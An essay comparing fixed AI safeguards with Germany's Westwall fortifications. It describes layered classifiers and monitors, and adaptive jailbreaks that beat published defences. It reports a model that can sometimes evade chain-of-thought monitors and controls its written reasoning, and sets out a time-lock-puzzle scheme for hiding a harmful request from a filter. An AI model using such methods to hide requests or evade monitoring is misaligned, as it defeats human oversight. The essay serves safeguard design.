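# Fixed safeguards around AI models: whether they become obsolete, and when to build them anyway

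## What safeguards around AI models are, and how they can lose value

A safeguard, also called a guardrail or safety layer, is any technical measure in or around an AI model meant to stop dangerous use. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that read what users type and what the model writes, or rules about who gets access. Developers concentrate safeguards on a few fields where a single successful misuse could do great damage, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and hacking.

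The stakes in those fields have risen quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model that it rates as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with it, describes the model's safeguards at length. On biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that one of the company's Claude models could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. Both companies offer these models to the general public, so the safeguards matter a great deal. But a safeguard built this year will have to work with next year's models and against next year's attackers. Does its value fall as they improve? If so, when is it still right to build one?

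### One dangerous request, layer by layer

Suppose that a stranger asks a leading model to write software for breaking into a power company's control systems.

The first safeguard is added during training, before any user makes a request. The developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, so that it learns to refuse. On OpenAI's test set of the most severe biology prompts, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tradeoff was a small rise in needless refusals of harmless biology questions, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

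Developers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan the traffic and flag or block what looks dangerous. An input classifier checks the stranger's request. In OpenAI's set-up, a fast classifier scans every conversation only to check whether its topic is biology, chemistry or hacking. If it is, as with the request about the power company, the system passes the conversation on for closer inspection.

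Other checks run while the model works on its reply. A language model produces each word using many internal numbers, called activations, and certain patterns in them tend to precede dangerous output. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on these activations. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is actually harmful, then either resumes or ends the reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that uses activations to screen all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a larger classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI does this with Astra mainly to catch the model itself going beyond its instructions,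 rather than to catch malicious users.

An output classifier then checks the reply, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about safety rules, which classifies each flagged reply by type of threat and blocks those in high-risk categories.

A company can simply refuse a blocked request. On most of its interfaces, Anthropic instead uses a fallback that sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the stranger gets that model's answer. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so the stranger gains almost nothing over using Opus 4.8 directly.

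The last layer is slower. When flags on an account pass certain thresholds, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review, sometimes followed by a human one. The company may then tighten the blocking on that account, withdraw its access to sensitive capabilities or ban the user. For biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that someone building a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one reply slipping past one layer. This reasoning is less reassuring for hacking, where OpenAI expects some attackers to spread permissible-looking steps across sessions and accounts.

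*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using a system at all, from system safeguards, which limit what they can get from it once they have access. Access settings can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that on a set of tasks that involve writing demonstration attacks on software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders.

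The older method was to block any message that contained a word from a hand-written list. This filter cost almost nothing to run, but it also blocked harmless messages, such as a historian's question about the atomic bomb, and missed dangerous requests that used other words. A classifier learns from examples what dangerous requests have in common, so it can catch wordings that nobody has listed. However, it can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw, whereas anyone who reads a word list knows exactly what it will miss.

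### Errors in both directions

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a toxin might reword the request and get an answer. Many jailbreaks work for only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole field, so a technique that gets answers about one pathogen also gets answers about the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This threshold is a convention, but it lets FAR.AI estimate the break cost, which is the money or expert time an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak.

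The opposite error is the false positive, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, as when a nurse asks what a blood test means and the system treats the question as weapons research. Developers accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on a band of requests that it knows are likely to be harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then reaches harmless material. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and the work users lose as a result should count as an ongoing drawback of the safeguard.

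Nobody in the field expects a single layer to hold, so developers combine several safeguards so that one failure does not open the whole system. This is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and two of the layers have added nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to keep their mistakes from coinciding. That should help, though assuming independence is optimistic when an attacker is searching for an attack that every layer misses.

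### Three ways of losing value

The most obvious way for a safeguard to lose value is for someone to break through it. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. Anthropic calls complete robustness probably impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse in which the developer often moves second, because training a model against a type of attack requires examples of it. A narrow jailbreak may reduce a safeguard's value only slightly, while a universal one can remove nearly all of its value in the affected field until the developer closes the gap.

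A safeguard can also become pointless without being broken, because attackers can use a different model. They may get the same help from a rival's model with weaker safeguards, or from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can therefore remove. In July 2026 FAR.AI found that the break cost of four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold, and concluded that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models available to attackers. But FAR.AI also points out that someone who tries one model after another may give up and settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention to get caught.

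A safeguard's value depends on how much more the guarded model could do for an attacker than what the attacker can get anyway. One criterion in Anthropic's proposed scale for grading jailbreaks is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A bypass of Claude Fable 5 that came to light in June 2026 yielded little by that measure, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same things. Once a freely available model can give attackers the same help as the guarded one, the safeguard permanently loses this value. The protection window is the time between a dangerous capability appearing in a guarded model and its becoming freely available elsewhere. The guarded model's developer has little control over how long that window lasts.

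A safeguard can also stop fitting because the system behind it has changed. Suppose a filter checks chat messages for dangerous instructions, and the developer then connects the same model to a computer, where it works as an agent that opens files, runs programs and carries out long tasks by itself. The filter works as well as it did when it was installed, but the harm now lies in the model's actions rather than its text, and any single message need not look alarming. Developers have adapted to this. Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's hacking classifiers toward long agent tasks, on the grounds that these make widespread abuse possible. OpenAI added simulated agent work to its safety training so that models learn to be safe when they act as well as when they answer.

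Smaller changes can also make a safeguard fit poorly. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. If a classifier were carried over unchanged, the patterns it detects might mean something else in the new model. A safeguard may also not work fully on every interface. OpenAI does not run its monitor for misaligned behaviour on one of Astra's programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still reads them, but it cannot join them into one sequence or pause the work automatically.

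The most worrying case at present is monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which are useful only as long as that text reveals what the model is doing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that undermine such monitoring, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that better base models and some design changes strengthen unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over written reasoning. They therefore expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, but concede that both measures are imperfect proxies. Outside OpenAI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the British institute's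 pre-release tests that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Astra already controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though this finding rests largely on tests that instructed it to try.

### Fixed and maintained safeguards

A fixed safeguard does not change after deployment, even as models and attackers do. A maintained safeguard is one that the developer keeps testing, retraining or replacing. The distinction depends on upkeep rather than technology, so a word list that an engineer revises every week is maintained, while a neural network that nobody has updated since launch is fixed. UK AISI treats upkeep as a separate category, "maintenance safeguards", and advises developers to reassess their defences regularly, because protection that is sufficient at launch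 may become inadequate as new jailbreaks appear.

Anthropic's biology classifier shows what maintaining a safeguard involves. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it on new data. Anthropic says the August 2026 revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The safeguard became more valuable because it interfered with fewer users. Anthropic also says harmful requests still generally trigger the new version, though this claim is less precise than the 85% figure.

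Some layers are easier to maintain than others. A developer can retrain a separate classifier in weeks and change an account rule even faster, but changing refusal training means changing the model's own parameters. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot update the safeguards in their copies. Upkeep can also take a lot of computing. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

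Paid maintenance can repair a break or refit a classifier to a new model, but it can't stop an attacker from getting the same help for free elsewhere. Even a well-maintained safeguard therefore has a limited useful life, the time during which it prevents enough harm to justify its running cost. A fixed safeguard's useful life may still be long enough to make it worth building. Germany's Westwall, a line of fortifications begun in 1936, is an earlier military example. Heavier guns had made many of its bunkers outdated within a few years, but the line still delayed the Allies in 1944.

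## What happened to the Westwall, 1936 to 1945

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned German fortifications west of the Rhine and for 50 kilometres east of it. Hitler broke the treaty in March 1936 by marching troops into the Rhineland, and army engineers soon began building there. The first works were weak and could only delay an attack along the main roads, according to *Entstehung, Bauten, Wirkung, Relikte. Die Geschichte des Westwalls im Überblick*, Schmachtenberg's history for a German state agency for civic education. By 1940 the line ran for about 630 kilometres, from Kleve, near the Dutch border, to the Swiss border, and parts were still unfinished.

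### The building programmes and what they displaced

The engineers had allowed about 15 years for the work because steel, money and labour were short. In 1937 they built roughly 500 bunkers and other works, and at the start of 1938 their steel supply was cut by 60%. But Hitler wanted to be able to attack Czechoslovakia from 1 October 1938, and he needed the western border to hold if France came to the Czechs' aid. He ordered 10,000 shelters and about 1,800 machine-gun bunkers to be built in four months. Much of the work went to Fritz Todt, the engineer who had run the building of the motorways.

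The builders missed the date by a wide margin. By Schmachtenberg's figures, at the end of September they had started 5,886 structures and poured the concrete for 2,380, and troops could have put up a makeshift defence from 1,255 of them. Earlier that month, Hitler had told the Nuremberg party rally that 17,000 bunkers would be complete before winter. Building went on for another year and a half. A further programme took in Aachen and Saarbrücken, which earlier plans had left in front of the line. When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, 16,455 works were finished, including 2,055 in an anti-aircraft zone further back. By May 1940 the total was 17,137.

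Other sources count differently. *The Siegfried Line* (the Allied name for the Westwall), a short article from the Deutsches Historisches Museum, Germany's national history museum, gives 14,000 bunkers, which is close to Schmachtenberg's 1939 total without the anti-aircraft zone. Some accounts include tunnels and tank traps and go above 18,000. The lowest figure comes from the US Army's official history, *The Siegfried Line Campaign* (MacDonald, 1963). Its second chapter, *The First U.S. Army*, gives only "more than 3,000" pillboxes (small concrete bunkers with an opening to fire through), bunkers and observation posts, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Schmachtenberg's figures are probably better because they come with dates and categories, but the sources disagree by a factor of five, which makes any estimate of cost per bunker uncertain.

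According to Schmachtenberg, the concrete ranged from 0.3 metres thick in the lightest type to 3.5 metres in the heaviest, with steel bars running through it in all three directions. MacDonald gives a thickness of three to eight feet (about 0.9 to 2.4 metres) for the walls and roof of a typical pillbox. Germany did not have enough high-grade armour plate, so the builders kept it mostly for openings that faced the enemy directly. They fitted ordinary rolled steel elsewhere, and for a while they built machine-gun bunkers with no plate at all.

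The Westwall's workforce had passed half a million by late September 1938, and the line used about a third of the cement that Germany produced in a year, according to *The First U.S. Army*. Schmachtenberg reports that civilian construction nearly stopped across the country as a result, during a housing shortage. Barracks were also delayed, and some soldiers had to sleep in tents in 1939. The programme took a large part of the country's postal buses to carry workers to the sites, and small farmers near the border lost their labourers to contractors who paid wages no farm could match.

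### A line built to buy time

The German army never planned on the Westwall being impregnable, although propaganda called it that. Its engineers had learned their trade on the Western Front in the First World War, where the army had held for four years behind deep belts of small positions. They knew that a determined attacker would get through any one position, and they wanted that to take long enough for reinforcements to arrive.

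An attack on the Westwall in 1939 would have gone roughly as follows. Troops in light posts near the border telephone a warning and fall back. The attackers then meet ditches, mines, wire and rows of concrete pyramids known as dragon's teeth. These stop the tanks, so the infantry has to go on without its heaviest support. As it tries to cross, machine guns fire on it from several bunkers at once. The bunkers, some only 30 metres apart, cover the approaches to one another. More bunkers lie behind them in a zone one to several kilometres deep, and in places there is a complete second line. Meanwhile the defender gathers mobile reserves behind the threatened sector. When the attackers are tired and thinned out, the reserves counterattack and drive them back.

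In MacDonald's account, neither Todt nor the army meant the line to halt an attack, and they planned to man any threatened sector with an infantry division for every five miles of front. The Deutsches Historisches Museum likewise says the military leadership knew the line could only delay an attack. A breakthrough alone therefore does not prove that the line failed. Whether it succeeded depends on how long it delayed an attack and whether Germany had a use for that time.

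The Westwall's engineers at first favoured elaborate gas-proof bunkers with armoured openings. Many of these bunkers protected a single machine gun that could not hurt a tank, which Hitler thought a poor use of concrete. In a memorandum of July 1938 he demanded large numbers of smaller, stronger shelters, where soldiers could sit out the shelling before going outside to fight with whatever weapons they had. Most of the finished line consisted of such shelters. Schmachtenberg points out that practically any German unit could still use them in 1944, because they needed no specialist crews and few built-in guns.

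### Did new weapons make it obsolete?

Weapons account for only part of the Westwall's decline, and different weapons defeated different parts of a bunker. The popular claim that new armour-piercing weapons had made the bunkers obsolete while workers were still building them is partly true, but it usually appears without a source.

The best early evidence comes from Belgium, where German troops landed gliders on Eben-Emael on 10 May 1940. It was a modern fort that commanded two important bridges near Maastricht. The troops attacked its armour with shaped charges, explosives with a hollow in one face that concentrates the blast into a narrow jet. Germany had kept these charges secret, and they worked very well. In the same campaign German guns fired straight at the openings of French and Belgian bunkers until the crews had to shut them, and engineers then walked up with explosives. Schmachtenberg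 notes that this showed Germany's enemies how to deal with the strongest fortifications of the day, and that the Allies later used some of the same methods on the Westwall. Germany stopped building the Westwall only after the armistice with France, so an effective way of attacking bunkers existed about seven weeks before construction stopped.

But someone had to reach the bunker alive to place a charge. US troops trained with demolition charges before attacking the Westwall north of Aachen in October 1944, then hardly needed them. One 25-pound charge placed against a rear door barely pushed it out of line. *Breaching the Siegfried Line* (1945), a study by the staff of XIX Corps, the American formation that made the attack, reports these details and is the closest thing there is to a field test of the armour-piercing claim.

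The concrete held up surprisingly well. Shells from 57-mm, 75-mm and 105-mm guns did little more than remove the camouflage unless they went in through an opening. An armoured 105-mm gun hit one pillbox 24 times from within 1,000 yards without penetrating. The exception was the 155-mm self-propelled gun, a heavy gun on a tracked vehicle, which in some cases broke through six feet of reinforced concrete with three to five hits. The commander of the battalion that fired these guns reported signs of penetration on every target, but a lieutenant who watched one of them score seven hits at about 1,500 yards saw it take off about four feet of concrete and thought the men inside were shaken but unhurt. The range may explain part of the difference, since the division's artillery staff had found that shells fired from under 2,000 yards broke up on the surface.

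Bombing was less effective. Planners scheduled 324 medium bombers for the first day, but most of the groups approached from the wrong direction and missed the target area. Some soldiers later captured had slept through the air raid in their pillboxes.

The Americans still captured the pillboxes, by attacking the openings and the crews. A typical pillbox could fire over an arc of only about 50 degrees. Riflemen and machine-gunners shot at the opening until nobody inside dared use it, tanks kept the neighbouring pillboxes from firing, and a small party went round to the unprotected back door. A tank shell or a shot from a bazooka, the US infantry's portable rocket launcher, was then usually enough to take the pillbox. One officer credited bazookas more than anything else. They were new and could pierce steel, which gives the popular claim some support, but only for doors and openings.

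Better tank guns are perhaps the clearest case of a weapon overtaking the line. By Schmachtenberg's account, the 76-mm and 90-mm guns on newer American vehicles went through the 10-centimetre steel plates around the bunkers' openings. But most of those plates were ordinary rolled steel, a weakness the builders had knowingly accepted because they had nothing better. Such guns were also uncommon at first. Most American medium tanks in the autumn of 1944 still had a shorter 75-mm gun, and vehicles with the 90-mm gun reached the front in numbers only in November.

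Germany itself developed the weapon that best fits the popular claim. The Röchling shell, a long, thin projectile of hard steel, could pass through well over four metres of reinforced concrete and bury itself in the earth below. German gunners tested it on captured Belgian and Czech forts, including in Belgium in 1942 and 1943. In theory it could defeat every bunker in the Westwall, but it was very inaccurate and posed little threat in practice. Its shots spread about 36 metres at a range of only 1,000 metres, and a pillbox was perhaps six to nine metres wide. Germany made about 6,000 of these shells and seems to have fired around 200.

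### Guns that no longer fitted

The bunkers also became less useful, though their concrete was as hard as ever, because the builders had shaped them around the weapons of the 1930s and the army then changed its weapons. MacDonald's chapter gives two examples. The smaller bunkers had openings made for the 1934 model of machine gun and could not take the 1942 model that had become standard. Few bunkers could hold an anti-tank gun larger than 37 mm. The 37-mm gun had worked well against the tanks of 1939, but by 1944 even the 75-mm gun, which fitted into a handful of bunkers, could not cope with the heaviest armour. The previous section described the same loss of fit in filters when the system around them changes.

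The army tried to adapt. Workers widened bunker openings with hammer and chisel, set the turrets of modern tanks into the ground, and in some places stood guns in the open with no protection. They also had to rewire the underground telephone network, which still followed the command structure of 1940. Tanks had become so much bigger and heavier that the dragon's teeth no longer stopped all of them.

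Germany did much of the damage itself. Three days after the armistice with France took effect in June 1940, the army halted construction and began removing beds, ventilation equipment and optical instruments. From 1942 much of the usable equipment went to the Atlantic Wall, the new line of coastal defences. Farmers buried dragon's teeth under soil to get their carts across, and some bunkers became stores for potatoes and turnips. The troops who fell back on the line in September 1944 found what MacDonald calls a "five-year old derelict", with almost no mines or barbed wire and few working communications.

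They also found no mobile reserves behind them, though the whole design depended on these. Germany had lost most of its army in the west during the summer. MacDonald treats the shortage of troops, both to man the line and to counterattack, as its most glaring weakness. The staff of XIX Corps were harsher. They thought the pillboxes rested on outdated methods of defence and were useless without mobile, aggressive troops around them. One battalion commander estimated that the pillboxes added 15% to the defensive strength of the terrain, against 40% for dug-in tanks and assault guns. The exact figures mean little, because they are one officer's impression in a study that opens by praising its own side's fighting ability. The ranking is more believable, since the officer had just fought against both.

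Of these causes, the lack of reserves probably did the most harm, and new weapons did not cause it. New weapons did defeat the doors, the armor plates and the small built-in guns, but most of the thick concrete still worked as intended in 1944.

### What the line still did

Germany got some of the Westwall's greatest benefits before anyone attacked it. *The First U.S. Army* credits the line with helping Hitler to bluff Britain and France at Munich in September 1938, when they agreed to hand the Czech border regions to Germany. The line was still largely a building site. It is hard to say how much it affected their decision, because both governments dreaded another war and France had trained its army to defend. In Schmachtenberg's view, the line in 1939 gave French politicians who did not want to fight a reason not to, and this seems about right for 1938 as well.

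The bluff continued in 1939 with a propaganda film that showed underground railways and huge stores of weapons. The railways belonged to fortifications on the eastern border, and the Westwall never got any. But the line did guard Germany's western border that September, when Germany sent its strongest divisions into Poland. A weak army group manned the bunkers while the French probed forward in the Saar region. French shells rarely hit a bunker, and those that did caused no real damage. France never made a serious attack, so nobody learned whether the line would have held. In May 1940 the German army used the line as a starting position for its own attack in the west.

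Four years later, on 11 September 1944, an American patrol crossed the river Our from Luxembourg and broke a rusty padlock off what looked like a barn but was an empty bunker. A farmer led the men to a viewpoint where they could see a whole line of fortifications with nobody in it. For a few days the way into Germany may have been open, at least in that sector.

The Allies could not make full use of the chance. Their supplies still came by lorry from Normandy. General Hodges, whose First Army had reached the border, ordered a pause of at least two days to bring up ammunition for an assault on a fortified line, but allowed limited probing attacks in the meantime. American intelligence on the bunkers was mostly four years old, and bushes had grown over the neglected bunkers, hiding many from the air. Further north, British and American forces tried to go round the end of the line by seizing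 a series of bridges in the Netherlands, but failed at the last one, in Arnhem.

German units used the time to move in. Most had been put together in a hurry, and they included airmen and sailors with no infantry training. Schmachtenberg doubts they could have survived a battle in the open. The bunkers sheltered them from shells and an unusually wet, cold autumn, and the buried telephone cables let them call for artillery. American troops broke into the line at Wallendorf in mid-September, but the Germans sealed off the gap. South of Aachen an American armoured force got through the first belt of bunkers on 15 September and mistakenly believed it had broken the Westwall. A second belt lay ahead in the Hürtgen Forest, where the fighting went on for weeks. In the far south, near Wissembourg, the strongest sector held out through the end of the year against bombers, tanks and heavy artillery.

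The Deutsches Historisches Museum's statement that the Allies broke through the line within days in 1944 seems to conflict with Schmachtenberg's judgement that the line had broadly served its purpose until the middle of December. Both can be true of different places. XIX Corps, for example, attacked on 2 October and had ended German hopes of holding its sector by 6 October. But it needed until 16 October to link up with the troops on the other side of Aachen, and in those two weeks Germany brought in roughly 20 battalions, some from as far as 250 miles away. They arrived piecemeal and failed, but the line had given Germany time to send them, which was the only thing its designers had meant it to do.

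The delay is harder to quantify. The bunkers caused only part of the nearly 140,000 American losses in the campaign from September to December, though writers sometimes attribute the whole figure to them. About half of the losses came from sickness, exposure, exhaustion and accidents. The fighting that MacDonald covers under the name of the Siegfried Line also includes the airborne landings in the Netherlands, the battle to open the port of Antwerp, street fighting in Aachen and the advance across the Roer plain. The Hürtgen Forest had bunkers, but it also had steep valleys, mud, and trees that burst under shellfire and showered splinters on the men below. Even where troops attacked the pillboxes directly, artillery and mortars caused most of the casualties. In one of XIX Corps' two assault regiments, they caused about 75% of the first day's casualties.

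The bunkers still contributed to some of those losses, because observers in concrete posts directed some of the guns, over cables that shelling could not easily cut. MacDonald, who thought the line's reputation in September 1944 was largely unearned, still concluded that "steel and concrete can lend backbone to a defense", even an outmoded one manned by old men.

### February 1945

In December 1944 Germany used its last reserves in an offensive through the Ardennes. By late January the survivors were back where they had started, with no reserves behind them. In mid-February the Americans attacked the Westwall again. General Patton, who commanded the US Third Army, wrote that its 90th Division put about 120 bunkers out of action in some 48 hours and lost fewer than 120 men.

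Patton was praising his own troops, and the numbers sound suspiciously round, but XIX Corps had used much the same tactics and weapons in October. After careful scouting, the attackers silenced the bunker's opening with rifles and machine guns and blew in the rear entrance with explosives or a 155-mm self-propelled gun at close range. The bunkers had hardly changed since October, but the Americans now knew exactly how to take them, and no German reserves were coming to interrupt. By 20 March resistance west of the Rhine had largely collapsed.

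The line's value therefore fell steeply within about five months. Weapons did not advance greatly in that time, so the age of the line's technology explains little of the drop. In the autumn the Americans had been experimenting in combat against a kind of fortification that few of them had seen before. They also set off test explosions on captured forts in France and Belgium to learn what their charges did to reinforced concrete. The line had been built quickly from standard designs, so once the Americans had worked out a routine for one pillbox, they could presumably repeat it easily on others.

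### The moral record

Any success of the Westwall was a success for Nazi Germany. The line guarded Germany's western border during the invasion of Poland, which made the war in the east easier to begin. Its construction relied on compulsion from 1938, when the government gave itself the power to assign any German to any job. After war broke out, the regime sent workers it considered lazy or disobedient to a punishment camp at Hinzert, which had begun as housing for Westwall labourers and became a concentration camp in July 1940.

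The rush to restore the line in 1944 was worse. On one day in September, Nazi party officials had about 248,000 people digging and repairing, including more than 12,000 members of the Hitler Youth and over 9,000 foreigners, mostly Soviet prisoners of war. Two weeks later the total had passed half a million. Allied aircraft attacked the work sites. The prisoners got so little food that many could no longer work, and some died.

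The delay itself led to far more deaths. Schmachtenberg estimates that the line gave the regime about four more months to murder Jews, Sinti and Roma, and other prisoners in its camps. Any such estimate is rough, for the same reasons that the military delay is hard to measure. But an account of what the Westwall achieved should include these deaths, as well as those of soldiers on both sides who died in the extra months of fighting. The case can still help to explain how a defence ages.

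### Metz, Douaumont and the limits of one case

The Westwall was outdated in several respects and still delayed a much stronger attacker. One case can't establish how often that happens, and nobody can know how far the Allies would have got on their limited fuel in autumn 1944 if the bunkers had not been there. Software also differs from bunkers. American soldiers had to take each pillbox separately and risked their lives doing it, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it within seconds, usually at little personal risk. But a developer can change a classifier in weeks, much faster than anyone could rebuild a bunker with two metres of concrete. The case is therefore useful for identifying possible causes of decline, but nearly useless for predicting how many years a safeguard will last.

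The ring of forts around Metz, in north-eastern France, offers a partial comparison with the Westwall. Germany built the forts between 1871 and 1916, while it ruled the area. Their designers spread the guns and shelters widely because long-range artillery could too easily destroy a compact fort. The forts played practically no part in the First World War, and by 1944 they were long out of date. Patton's Third Army still needed two months to take Metz, although he reportedly called fixed fortifications "monuments to man's stupidity". Supply shortages caused some of the delay, but Schmachtenberg attributes a good part of it to the quality of the old design.

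At Verdun the French made the opposite mistake and disarmed a fort that was still sound. In 1914 the heaviest German artillery had forced one Belgian and French fort after another to surrender, and senior officers concluded that forts were obsolete. In 1915 the French command stripped Fort Douaumont, the largest at Verdun, of most of its guns and garrison for use elsewhere. In February 1916 a small German party got inside and took it almost without a fight because, as Schmachtenberg explains, nobody had assigned soldiers to defend it. The French then discovered that the modern forts around Verdun withstood shelling surprisingly well when troops held them. The command had based its judgment on forts that Belgium and France had failed to modernise, whereas Verdun's best works had a strengthening layer of concrete.

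## The view that fixed safeguards lose value as capabilities rise

Many researchers who study attacks on AI models expect any fixed safeguard to lose value, partly because attackers learn and partly because the model behind it keeps getting stronger. They worry that a developer will go on trusting a safeguard because it did well in tests when it was new.

### Who moves last

A developer has to commit to a filter before knowing how people will attack it. After that, anyone with an account can send a request, see whether the filter blocks it, revise it and try again. The filter has to stop every dangerous request, however people phrase it, because an attacker needs only one to get through.

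Persistence greatly improves an attacker's chances, so the success rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to how well a filter will hold up against someone who keeps trying. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts and above 99% after 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts, but one who keeps varying the same bad idea may never succeed, and the developer may ban the account first.

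The attacker and the developer take turns, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe the developer as often moving second. But when a safeguard is fixed, the developer never responds to the attacker's move.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most published tests don't let the attacker adapt to the defence. Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, so a good score mainly shows that the defence stops known attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. In image recognition research too, simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences that had appeared at top conferences.

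However, the team had plenty of computing power, and when it attacked detectors, its search program had access to their confidence scores, which a commercial service can hide. The team wanted to learn whether a defence could hold at all, rather than how hard it would be to break. The result is strong evidence that a good score at launch can mean very little, but it doesn't show how long a commercial safeguard lasts.

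Attackers can also use more capable models. Some of the team's attacks used a language model to suggest and refine attempts, but in 2025 groups of people still did better than this automated search. If newer models do as well as people, attacks will take less skill and time, although developers can use the same models to test their own safeguards.

### What a weaker filter cannot catch

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, a filter with much less computing power than the model will always have gaps, however thoroughly the developer tests it. Their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), written for a leading machine-learning conference, added experiments.

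The proof concerns a powerful model that will produce something harmful if a user asks in the right way, and a filter that screens the model's inputs. The filter's developers can train it on data and query the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals once it is in use. It also runs much faster than the model. The filter must let ordinary requests through, so it can't simply block everything, and those requests must be too varied for anyone to list them all.

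The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known design in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with r, squaring t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows just n, r and t has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by first reducing the huge exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

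If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and the puzzle takes a million squarings, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. Since 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, the solution is 2^16 mod 77, which is 9. The maker needs four squarings instead of a million. Anyone can factor 77, so real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut, but cryptographers have believed it for decades.

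The argument is roughly that an attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a dangerous request from the filter. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, so the result looks like random digits until someone solves the puzzle. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose between likely words. If the attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted digits, the program writes a request that reads like any ordinary one. To notice anything wrong, the filter would have to distinguish the digits from truly random ones, and it doesn't have enough computing time for that. The model has enough to work back from the words to the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request.

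So the filter either lets the hidden request through or blocks a large share of harmless ones. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that reword a request instead of rejecting it, as long as the rewording is mild enough for a hidden signal to survive.

The assumption that filters are weaker than models is realistic. A filter that reads every request has to use little compute and run quickly, or it would slow down every answer. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that filters' small size makes them attractive but also limits their security.

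The proof has an implication for fixed safeguards, although it is not about change over time. If a developer keeps the same filter but puts a stronger model behind it, the gap in computing power between the two widens. The new model can then solve some puzzles that were too hard for the old model and are still too hard for the filter.

A second proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), does not depend on the gap in computing power. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. Vassilev treats guardrails as a finite set of rules for separating acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, and argues that some harmful prompt will always get past them. Adding a rule to block that prompt leaves the set finite, so another harmful prompt can get past it. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced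 the result in June 2026 as a reason to give up "one and done" security for AI.

This conclusion is broader than the one about filters but less informative, because it guarantees that a gap exists without indicating how hard it is to find. NIST notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one. A developer can also close many gaps by blocking far more than necessary. That would fail Vassilev's definition of success, which requires acceptable requests to go through, but it may be sensible in a field like biological weapons.

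### What the proof about filters leaves open

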